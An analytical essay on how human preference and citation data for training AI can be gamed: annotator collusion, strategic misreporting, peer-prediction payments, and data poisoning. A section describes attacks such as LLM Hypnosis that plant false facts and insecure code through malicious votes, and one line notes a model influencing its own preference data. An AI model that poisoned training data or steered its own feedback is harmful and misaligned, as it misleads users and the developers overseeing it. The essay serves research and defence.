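*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open dataset for training chatbots, built with more than 13,500 volunteers. It contains 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Machines wrote 8,576 of the messages. Volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the replies an AI assistant should give, then ranked one another's replies. Writing opening prompts was so popular that the project needed a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 10,968 were complete, and most of the rest were single prompts still waiting in the lottery.

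Contributors earned points and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points came later and depended on other users. A reply could earn its author many points if others ranked it highly, and the author could lose points if others marked it as spam or voted it down. Because rankings supplied preference data and also affected leaderboard positions, contributors had a motive to help their friends, repay good rankings and mark down their rivals.

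The system limited the damage one person could do. Under the settings in the paper, each reply needed three reviews and three rankings. The project merged the rankings with a voting rule that accepts the strongest majorities first and skips any that would contradict them. Two strangers who agree that one reply is better outvote a friend of the reply's author, but the friend's ranking decides the result when the strangers disagree.

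With thousands of contributors, a friend should rarely be among a reply's three random rankers, unless that friend was one of the small number of people who did much of the work. Someone who did a tenth of all the rankings would be among the three rankers of about 30% of replies. In languages with few contributors, the same people would often rank each other's replies. Contributors could also rate any message on the site for quality or spam, so they didn't have to wait for a friend's message to come up.

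Kilcher and colleagues did not measure whether contributors returned favours. A test could take two contributors, Ana and Ben, and compare Ana's ranking of Ben's replies with the other two rankings of the same replies, before and after Ben had ranked Ana's. This would require the individual rankings, but the paper describes the release of a merged rank for each reply.

The project focused more on spam. The site automatically removed messages that several users had flagged. A "Trollboard", visible to moderators, listed the contributors with the most reports and negative votes, and moderators could delete everything a user had written. Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective but give no figures. An automated toxicity detector gave deleted messages higher average scores than retained ones, for example 1.97% against 0.57% for obscenity. These scores show that moderators removed some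 nasty messages, but they don't measure favouritism.

Some contributors also submitted answers pasted from ChatGPT. The project banned people it caught doing this and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some generated text must have got through. In its guidelines, the project asked for concise replies and told rankers not to judge by length, but it also put a progress bar under the reply box that encouraged contributors to write more.

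Of 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The project recruited respondents through its Discord chat server, so they may not represent all contributors. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably overrepresents the values and interests of the most active contributors. Reward models trained on the rankings did not bring the consistent improvement OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. The researchers suspect this is partly because their volunteers ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's annotators ranked the output of the model being trained.

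### Careless labels and borrowed answers

Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which more than 20% of preference labels were noisy. A company can catch some careless labels with golden questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies these questions as a basis for checking and paying annotators. Golden questions work best when one answer is clearly better. A golden question about which of two condolence messages is warmer would mostly test whether the annotator shares the company's taste.

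Some workers hand the task to a language model. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used one to summarise texts. The share may be lower for preference labels, since choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary. But using a language model is harder to detect there, because a click contains no text for software to check for signs of machine writing. A reward model trained on such labels would learn a language model's preferences while its developers believed they had collected human judgements.

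None of these papers measures how often annotators share answers or accounts. Sharing would make the usual checks unreliable, because people who copy one another's answers would each appear reliable, and honest people with different tastes who use the same account would appear to be one unreliable annotator.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

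The researchers also used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. One researcher judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the paired ratings, the two scores differed by more than 30 points, though some annotators may have seen a real difference between the prompts.

The paper's best-known result is that, in a simulation on PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five for each prompt, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above the middle of the scale. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing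 only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while 28, the sum of the two counts, is 18.6% of about 150. If the second calculation is right, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Splitting the annotators at random would also flip some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

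Ghafouri and colleagues also write that filtering shifts the average rating by about 13 points, but in their analysis 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by roughly half as much.

The consistency measure can also count reasonable differences in ratings as inconsistency, because prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 5 points to a question about choosing a strong password and 85 to one about reading a colleague's email will have a high variance within the theme, though both ratings are sensible. The more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, so filtering out the others would make the labels stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The annotators' age, politics and other recorded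 traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a vendor could not easily use them to screen annotators in advance.

A more direct check is to ask the same question twice. Liu and colleagues favour monitoring whether annotators agree with themselves over relying on experts, because it allows for differences in taste. An annotator who picks between two answers at random will contradict themselves on about half the repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The check won't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because their choices will be consistent.

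Developers could also keep every annotator and learn how far to trust each one. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a trust value for each person. With a gap of 1, someone with a trust value of 1 should choose the better option 73% of the time, someone at 0 half the time, and someone at −1 only 27% of the time. The method can therefore learn from a person who is reliably wrong by reversing their labels. It worked well in simulated control tasks, but the researchers did not test it on judgements of text. It also needs most annotators to be reliable, because if most picked the longer answer, it would give low trust values to the honest minority.

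### Paying for agreement

Suppose two annotators are each paid ten cents whenever they agree on which of two answers is correct. If they judge honestly and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, they are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Over 1,000 questions, each earns about $68. If both always pick the longer answer instead, they agree every time and each earns $100.

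Whether an annotator earns more by judging on length depends on how many others do the same. If length is unrelated to correctness, an honest annotator and one who judges by length will agree half the time. When everyone else is honest, an honest annotator earns more, with 68% agreement against 50% for someone using the shortcut. When everyone else judges by length, an honest annotator earns half as much as someone using the shortcut. The shortcut becomes more profitable once just over a quarter of the others use it, and each additional person who adopts it then makes honesty less profitable.

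Annotators can all end up judging by length without colluding, because it is an obvious cue. Annotators who colluded through a group chat could agree on any rule, or simply share their answers.

### Peer prediction

Agreement pay also discourages annotators from reporting rare problems. Suppose one answer in ten contains an error, and annotators still judge correctly 80% of the time. An annotator who thinks they have found an error should expect only 38% of colleagues to see one too, because many apparent errors are false alarms. They are therefore more likely to match a colleague if they don't report the error.

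In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution known as peer prediction. The operator turns each annotator's report into a forecast of what another person will report and pays the annotator for the forecast's accuracy. In this example, reporting an error produces a forecast of a 38% chance that the other person will also report one, while reporting no error produces a forecast of 22%. With a suitable payment formula, and provided that the others are honest, an annotator who has seen an error earns more on average by reporting it, even though most colleagues will probably disagree.

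The operator has to know how common errors are and how accurate the annotators are. Dishonest reporting can also be stable. If everyone else always reports "no error", the 22% forecast is closer to the truth, so an annotator earns more by doing the same.

Later schemes avoid the need for this prior knowledge by using many questions. Zhang and colleagues trace the approach to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013). An annotator earns a bonus for agreeing with another annotator on the same question and receives a penalty when their answers to two different questions match. If the correct answer appears first half the time, the honest pair from the previous example match on 68% of shared questions and 50% of different ones, so their average score is 0.18. Two people who always click the first answer match every time in both cases, so they score zero.

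However, two annotators who always pick the longer answer still score 0.5, nearly three times as much as the honest pair. They always match on the same question but only half the time on different questions, because the longer answer is sometimes first and sometimes second. Copying labels from the same chatbot causes the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues address this by comparing only questions on which the suspected shortcut gives the same answer. If the longer answer comes first in both questions, people who follow length match on both and their score falls to zero, while the honest pair still score 0.18. To catch people who use chatbots, the operator has a chatbot label the questions and compares only those it labelled the same. In tests with two datasets of subjective labels and five language models, the method was good at identifying simulated cheats who copied a model or guessed on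 some questions. The researchers warn that detecting people who form an opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's may require many verified answers. The operator also has to guess which shortcut people are using.

These multi-question schemes assume that the questions are interchangeable, but comparisons are not. If A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this connection in a payment rule that requires only one comparison from each person. Suppose you report that A beats B. A second person compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. You gain two points if they report that A beats C and C beats B, lose two if they report that B beats C and C beats A, and otherwise get nothing.

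Chen and colleagues prove that if people judge by a common standard, then honesty is stable and pays at least as well as any other strategy that everyone might adopt. A common standard here means that if response A usually beats C and C usually beats B, A beats B even more often. The proof covers strategies based on a person's own judgement of the pair, not on an outside cue such as length. Lengths always form a consistent order, so annotators who all followed length would still do well.

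Chen and colleagues say their scheme could be used to train language models, but they tested it on people's sushi preferences and on data from the music site Last.fm. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, but the peers are models. One model predicts another's answer with and without access to a third model's answer to the same question. No developer appears to have reported using peer prediction to set the pay of the people who label its reward-model data. All the payment schemes described here assume that annotators care about their pay and not about how the trained model will behave.

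## Labellers who misreport to steer the model

An annotator who earns ten cents a label may not care what the finished chatbot does, but other people do. A campaigner may want it to favour a political party, and a programmer may want shorter answers. If their feedback helps to train the model, they have a reason to misreport their preferences, and losing ten cents a label is unlikely to stop them.

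Suppose three labellers are deciding how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale where zero is neutral, positive numbers are formal and negative numbers are chatty. They want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If they report honestly and the developer takes the average, the setting is 0.43. If the first labeller reports −0.5 instead, the average becomes 0.2, as he wanted. The third can respond by reporting 1.8, which brings the average to the 0.6 she wants. Each then has a reason to exaggerate further.

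With the median (the middle report), honest labellers get 0.5. If the first labeller reports −0.5, the result stays the same, because his honest report was already below the middle. He could change it only by reporting more than 0.5, which would move it further from what he wants. Similarly, the third labeller wants a higher result but could only lower it, and the second already has the result she wants. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. The first labeller may strongly dislike 0.5, while the other two would barely mind a change.

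### Exaggerating with clicks

A labeller who compares two answers can't enter a false score, but can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats consistency as a sign of strong preference. Someone with a mild preference for short answers, a score gap of 0.41, should choose the short one 60% of the time. If he chooses it 95% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 2.94, about seven times as large, even though no single choice looks dishonest.

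Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what such labellers can achieve. In their model, each person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as detail or warmth. Every labeller receives a fixed set of comparisons. Honest labellers choose according to their true weights, while strategic ones choose as if they had different weights. Labellers care about how the trained model behaves, not about the reward scores. The developer wants to maximise the labellers' average satisfaction.

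The researchers show that two existing methods are not strategyproof, because a labeller can gain by using false weights. The first, Pessimistic Social Welfare, adds up the labellers' estimated rewards and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose a chatbot can answer in one of two styles. Style A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while style B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. The first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. If both report honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the method chooses A.

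Now the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes detail. He appears to get nothing from A, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. His real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second labeller's falls to zero.

The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to protect whoever is least satisfied. The same lie works there if the second labeller values detail and warmth equally. The first labeller seems to get nothing from A, so the method chooses B.

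A single labeller who misreports can also harm the others far more than he benefits. Suppose nine labellers each get 1 point from style A and nothing from style B, while the tenth gets nothing from A and 0.01 points from B. Style B also puts a decorative border around each answer, which none of the ten cares about. If the tenth labeller chooses as though the border were worth 10 points, B's total beats A's by 10.01 to 9. He gains 0.01 points, and the other nine lose 1 point each.

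Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one strategic labeller can make Pessimistic Social Welfare lose almost all the achievable value. The trick works because one person is allowed to claim as much as the nine honest labellers combined. If nobody could claim more than 2 points, B would lose, but someone who really suffered ten points of harm from style A couldn't report all of it.

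### What a guarantee of honesty can cost

A strategyproof method, which removes every incentive to lie, may perform badly even when every labeller is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such a method with k labellers can do k times worse than the best policy.

Their proof rewrites any election as a training problem in which answers replace candidates, each labeller ranks all the answers, and the chatbot must give one of them. A strategyproof training method would therefore also provide a strategyproof voting rule. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if at least three candidates can win and the rule involves no chance, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides. A majority vote between two fixed candidates is also strategyproof, but it can never elect a third candidate, even one every voter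 prefers.

Suppose there are ten labellers and the first is the dictator. His favourite answer is the one the other nine like least, and his second choice is their favourite. Each person gets 1 point from their first choice, just under 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest. The dictator's favourite gives the group a total of about 1 point, when his second choice would have given it nearly 10.

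Choosing the dictator by lottery does not avoid the problem. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. A random labeller's favourite is again worth about 1 point in total, while the shared second choice is worth nearly 10. Gibbard also showed that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictatorships with rules that choose between two fixed answers. If the list of answers is long enough, those two will rarely include the shared second choice.

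The factor of k is the worst case. When labellers mostly agree, one person's favourite answer will suit nearly everybody, so guaranteeing honesty makes the result only slightly worse.

### Taking the median of each preference

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the election result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. In the example with detail and warmth, the only choices were A and B, so the first labeller could get more detail only by giving up warmth. If the chatbot could combine any amount of detail with any amount of warmth, he would have no reason to lie about warmth.

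The method first estimates each labeller's weights from that person's choices, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers, and chooses the policy that does best when the true weights are as unfavourable as the margins allow.

Because rewards are weighted sums, the best amount of a feature is always the maximum or the minimum. Only the sign of the feature's median weight matters, so the method is effectively a majority vote on whether to have more or less of it. A labeller who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, since their vote already counts towards more warmth, and pretending to want less could only move the result the wrong way. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be perfectly strategyproof.

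In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from a limited number of choices, and an error can put a labeller on the wrong side. This leaves a small incentive to misreport. The researchers prove an upper limit on the gain from misreporting. The limit roughly halves each time the number of comparisons per labeller quadruples. It also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the chatbot might do, including behaviour that only a labeller who misreports would ask for. Labellers can't weaken this protection, because they don't choose the comparisons.

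The method's loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for coverage, where d is the number of features, k the number of labellers and n the number of comparisons each one makes. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 labellers to 40 halves the first. To keep the second from growing, each labeller would have to make 16 times as many comparisons, which means 64 times as many in total.

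The first term relies on the median approaching the mean as more labellers join. This happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but may not when a small group feels strongly. Suppose nine labellers in ten slightly like decorative symbols in a chatbot's answers, with a weight of 1. The tenth has a weight of −30 because she uses a screen reader, which reads the name of every symbol aloud. However many people join in these proportions, the median remains 1 and the chatbot uses as many symbols as it can. The mean is −2.1, so a chatbot that followed the mean would use none.

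The theory also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The reward models behind chatbots are neural networks, which can combine features in more complicated ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards to future work.

### When only the direction of a choice counts

Developers often pool all labels without estimating each person's preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse this practice in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, again assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features. They prove that a model trained on pooled labels satisfies people exactly as much, on average, as a lottery that picks a labeller at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. The proof assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that the labellers judged.

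If honest labellers always choose the answer they prefer, the only way to misreport is to choose the other one. That can only make the unwanted answer more likely, so nobody gains from it, and ordinary pooled training is strategyproof in this limit.

It is not strategyproof when honest labellers are less consistent. Suppose ten people contribute equally, and one of them mildly prefers short answers and would honestly choose them 60% of the time. If he always chooses the short answer instead, he raises its overall share by four percentage points, a tenth of the gap between 60% and 100%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that he gains a little more with each further exaggeration. He has far less influence than the liar with the decorative border, because he can't choose the short answer more than 100% of the time.

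The Bradley-Terry model assumes that an honest labeller sometimes chooses the answer they like less. "Lying" is an odd word for what an annotator does when they think carefully and pick the better answer every time, since they are only following instructions. If everybody did this, nobody would have an incentive to exaggerate, but the labels would no longer contain information about how much each person cared.

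The screen-reader user would again be worse off. If everyone voted consistently, nine-tenths of the answers would contain symbols, even though plain text is worth 30 points to her and symbols are worth only 9 to the others combined. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total score. The loss is largest when a few people feel strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

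No such extreme case appeared in four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In each, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total satisfaction. But some of the 2,387 annotators who compared chatbot answers were worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. This happened under pooled training, under the strategyproof rule and even when the model maximised total satisfaction.

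The strategyproof limit also applies only to a model that reproduces the vote shares. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where strong optimisation turns a 60-to-40 vote into nearly uniform output, as it did for the answers in the friends' style.

### Poisoned preferences

Some people want to plant a specific falsehood or fault in a model, whatever the other labellers think. Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of training data *poisoning*. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) separates two kinds of attack on preference data. Attackers can change the labels on existing pairs, as in *RLHFPoison* (2023), or add new pairs. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies adding pairs to make a language model produce certain text more often.

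Both kinds require some control over the dataset. An ordinary chatbot user has less control, because the chatbot writes every answer and the user chooses only the prompt and the vote. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this limited control is enough to change the model for everyone. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a mix of simulated malicious feedback and ordinary preference data, and checked their results on the similarly sized Qwen 2.5-7B. Their targets included invented facts about a fictional animal called a wag, fake financial news and insecure computer code.

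To see how much preference training could change the model, the researchers first let the attacker put finished examples directly into the training data, which a user cannot do. When 200 of the 2,000 examples (10%) were malicious, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who monitored only that score would have seen no sign of the attack.

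The attacker who could only write prompts and vote also planted false facts and fake news and made the model write less secure code. The researchers report that hundreds of interactions were enough. The rates of 97% and 93% don't apply to this attacker.

The attack worked with both KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes, and DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. Both methods train the language model without a separate reward model. The results therefore show that malicious votes can change what a model states as fact, but not how much of the change would remain if the votes were used to train a reward model, which then trained the chatbot.

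A tenth of the data is also a large share for one person to supply. For example, 200 malicious votes added to the 100,000 hearts behind Meta's Love reward model would make up only 0.2% of the total. However, Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples, not on their share of the training data. If this also holds for votes, having more honest users would offer little protection.

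None of these studies documents such an attack on a deployed chatbot. Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback and trained their own copies of the models. Companies don't publish their users' votes, so outsiders would struggle to recognise a real attack. The lack of a documented case in these studies is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

A model may also influence its own preference data, as *Alignment Tampering* points out, because people usually compare answers that the model itself wrote.

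### Telling attackers from honest minorities

Developers could try to find and delete malicious votes. This is the most widely used defence against other kinds of poisoning, but *Best-of-Venom* found it ineffective for preferences because the poisoned pairs were difficult to detect. The attack became weaker when the reward model and the language model were trained on separate data. Separating the data doesn't require developers to decide who is honest, but it leaves less data for each model.

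Other defences estimate how far to trust each person. The method of Hosseini and colleagues does this, and can also reverse a person's labels. In one set of simulations, with three reliable labellers and a fourth who tended to prefer the worse option, it learned the correct ranking in all 200 runs. With one reliable labeller and three hostile ones, it never did, because it treated the hostile majority as reliable and reversed the honest labels. The researchers call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

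Even with three reliable labellers and one hostile one, only 36% of runs succeeded when the reward model began with large random scores instead of zeros. The method had started by treating as reliable any labellers who happened to agree with the random scores.

This method can benefit from a consistently hostile labeller, because reversed hostile labels contain information and random ones do not. In a simulated walking task with five labellers and 500 comparisons, the final score was 263 when two labellers were reliable and three answered at random. Replacing one of the random labellers with a hostile one raised the score to 533. The method gave less weight to labellers who were hostile only some of the time, but did not reverse their labels.

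Hosseini and colleagues did not test honest minorities, but their method would probably treat some of them as misreporting. If most comparisons depended on decorative symbols, the screen-reader user would consistently disagree with the other nine labellers. Her trust value would become negative, and the method would count her votes for plain text as votes for symbols, whereas a filter would only ignore her votes.

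She would be safer in a more varied dataset. If symbols decided only 30% of the comparisons and she agreed with the other labellers on the rest, she would look fairly reliable and keep a positive trust value. But an attacker who votes normally on all but one topic would look reliable for the same reason. A developer who checks each topic separately would be more likely to notice the attacker, but also to exclude her.

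The same problem arises with questions of fact. Suppose 100 people rate an answer about a medicine and 85 approve of it. Ten pharmacists reject it because they know the dose is wrong, and five people reject it because a competitor paid them to. If the developer discards every rating that disagrees with the majority, two-thirds of the discarded ratings will be from the pharmacists, who were right about the dose.

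The developer can settle the question about the medicine by looking up the dose or asking the pharmacists for their reasons. Checking accounts would also help if the five hostile votes came from one person. A preference for plain text is harder to verify, because an attacker could give the same explanation as the screen-reader user.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of satisfaction. In their data on chatbot answers, this kept every annotator at or above the minimum, but average satisfaction fell as the minimum rose. Protecting a small number of annotators caused most of this drop because it greatly reduced everyone else's satisfaction. The guarantee depends on reported preferences, so someone who pretended to suffer might receive the same extra weight as someone who really did.

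The developer can sometimes avoid choosing between people who disagree. If each user could turn symbols on or off, the screen-reader user would get plain text without changing what the other nine see, and nobody would gain by exaggerating. This does not work when one decision affects everyone, such as which patient receives a donated kidney.

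## Citations as a training signal for scientific judgement

Scientists cite earlier papers to credit their authors and to show what a new paper builds on. Universities consider citation counts when they hire and promote, so scientists had reasons to inflate the counts long before anyone trained AI on them. Someone who cites a friend's paper is usually trying to help the friend's career, not to influence a model.

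Developers can turn citations into preference data much as they do with forum votes. They take two comparable papers and label the one with more citations as better.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts to train a model to judge research papers, then used that model to train another that proposes research ideas. They started with 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, often before peer review. They paired papers from the same narrow subject category and a similar date, because fields differ in how much they cite and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 26 citations therefore ranks above one with 18, but a pair with 100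 and 75 is dropped. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

The judge is a language model that receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, but no author names. It writes out its reasoning and picks one. For each pair, the researchers sampled eight answers, gave each a reward of 1 if it picked the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and trained the model to produce more answers like those that scored above the average for the eight.

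They tested the judge on pairs it had not seen. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the judge had to be right both times, so random guessing would score only 25%. These are the results for the largest Qwen3 judge, which has 30 billion parameters:

| What decides the better paper | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
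| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test. The judge led by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, while the judge did better on mathematics and on physics, its main training subject.

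A language model may remember that an older paper became famous. In one example, the judge's reasoning includes the claim that a 2018 paper had more than 10,000 citations. The papers from 2025 are a better test of prediction. On 194 pairs posted after the release of the original Qwen model, training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory can't explain the whole gain.

The high score on conference reviews is partly due to easy pairs. The researchers used only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, and the median gap between paired submissions was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result for online attention, which covers social media and news, shows that the judge learned something broader than citation habits, but a judge that spots fashionable topics would also do well on this test.

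### How social ties shape citations

*Citation proximus* (Kozlowski, Pradier and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely scientists are connected to the people they cite, using 264,436 citations in US economics. Two papers are zero steps apart if they share an author, one step apart if an author of one has written with an author of the other, and so on. Any two papers are typically about six steps apart, compared with about four when one cites the other. Nearly 20% of the citations are self-citations, where the two papers share an author.

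Colleagues also tend to work on similar subjects, so the researchers accounted for how similar the abstracts were and how often each paper was cited overall. A shared author still raised the probability of a citation by 25 percentage points, and a direct co-author raised it by more than 10, compared with authors at least six co-authorship steps apart. These increases apply to a sample in which about half the pairs were real citations. A typical paper cites almost none of the other papers in its field, so the increase for a random pair would be far smaller.

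The effect of similar content fell between that of a shared author and that of a direct co-author, so citations reflect relevance as well as acquaintance. Prestige, measured by the cited authors' total citations, mattered much less for any single citation. But a famous economist has this small advantage with every potential reader, while a co-author's large advantage is limited to a few. Prestige can therefore bring many citations, which then increase it further. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage the Matthew effect.

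According to *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (2026), *A small world of citations?* (2011) put self-citation rates at around 20% in the natural and medical sciences and 10% in the social sciences and humanities. Kozlowski's figure for economics is higher, perhaps because the team counted only citations within a collection built around groups of co-authors. The 2011 paper also found that self-citation rates stay steady over time, whereas the tendency to cite co-authors varies widely between fields.

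These figures don't show why people cite their colleagues. Scientists know their own group's work best and often continue it, and *A small world of citations?* warns that close-knit researchers who use one another's work aren't necessarily practising nepotism. Self-citation may also attract attention. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* cites a study by Fowler and Aksnes in which self-citation increased later citations from other people. This resembles the effect of a planted vote on Reddit, but scientists choose which of their papers to cite and may choose the better ones.

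### Cartels, coercion and bought citations

A citation cartel is a group whose members agree to cite one another. In coerced citation, an editor or reviewer presses authors to add references, for example to the editor's own journal. Both are hard to count because a reference list doesn't show who asked for each reference. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, consider it virtually impossible to know for certain whether someone cited a paper out of necessity or to game the system.

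They did show that citations can be bought. They invented a scientist, used a language model to write 20 papers under that name, and set up a profile on Google Scholar, the search engine for academic work. They then paid a company a small fee for 50 citations.

They also examined five real profiles with suspicious citation patterns. In these scientists' best years, 96% of their Google Scholar citations were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43% for similar scientists. They then checked the ten papers that cited each scientist most heavily. Eighteen of these 50 papers listed the scientist's work in the bibliography but never cited it in the text. One two-page paper listed 29 such references.

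The study proposes a score for scientists who receive a large share of their citations in bulk from the same papers. In a database of more than 200 million papers, 485 scientists scored at least 5, as did four scientists known from public scandals. The study doesn't estimate how many scientists buy citations, and a high score doesn't prove misconduct. Researchers may have good reasons to cite dozens of a pioneer's papers together.

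Journals can retract papers when they discover manipulation. In one of the four scandals, a guest editor's abuse of peer review led to hundreds of retractions. Clarivate, which publishes journal impact factors, can withhold one if the journal's citations look manipulated. Google Scholar has been easier to fool because it indexes documents that no journal has selected. In 2012, *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* described an experiment in which documents attributed to a non-existent researcher added fake citations to real profiles, and criticised the lack of any way for users to report fraud. Sanctions may also come too late for a training set, because a developer who has already downloaded the citation counts will still have the old numbers.

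### When extra citations change a label

Self-citations matter when one of the two papers being compared has many more of them than the other. If they made up the same share of every paper's total, they would do little harm, because the better paper would still be ahead.

Suppose two equally good physics papers each receive 15 citations from strangers. One team then writes eight follow-up papers that all cite its original paper. The count is now 23 to 15, which is just enough for Tong and colleagues to include the pair and label the self-cited paper as better. Eight bought citations would have the same effect. At this threshold, eight extra citations can decide any pair otherwise tied at 18 or fewer.

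The labels use total citation counts, and the researchers describe no step that removes self-citations. It is unknown how many pairs this affects. The judge receives no names, so it can learn about social ties only through the text. If a large research group has its own term for a method and its members often cite one another, the judge could learn to favour any abstract that contains the term.

### What the author control rules out

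Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge was just recognising the work of well-known scientists or universities. They collected 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer-science professor, in the same subject category and the same quarter of the year, so recognising the professor or university would not help the judge choose between them. A second test used 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts. Across both tests and two sizes of judge, training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

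For the 30-billion-parameter judge, this is close to the gain of 10.1 points on computer science in the main test. But the smaller, four-billion-parameter judge gained at most 11.8 points here, compared with 19.2 in the main test. It may have relied partly on cues that the controls removed, or the new pairs may have left less room for improvement. This matters because Tong and colleagues used the smaller judge to train the idea generator.

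The author control matches only one person. The professor may have written one paper with a student and the other with a famous team at Google, whose colleagues then cited it. One paper may also have had a press release or mentioned a popular AI model in its abstract. The topic control makes it harder to win by choosing the more fashionable subject, but it doesn't match the authors, and no test matches both topic and authors.

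The controls don't even rule out self-citation. If the professor continues one project and drops the other, every follow-up paper may cite the first and none the second. The controls test which clues the judge uses, but they can't show why people cited the winning papers.

A developer could investigate that by recounting the citations without those from the paper's authors and their co-authors, training a second judge on the new labels, and seeing where the two judges disagree. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* introduces a free tool that breaks down citation networks and includes a step for detecting co-authors. The new count would have its own bias, since it would also leave out citations from the people best placed to know whether the work was useful.

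### Rewarding ideas by their win rate

To train the idea generator, Tong and colleagues gave a language model the titles and abstracts of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. For each paper, the model wrote eight ideas for follow-up research, each written as a title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with the other seven, and an idea's reward was the share of those comparisons it won. Training made ideas with above-average rewards more likely.

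The average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. If all eight ideas are worthless, the one that wins most often still gets a high reward. The win rate ranks the model's ideas by the judge's preference, but it does not measure whether any of them would be worth a year's work.

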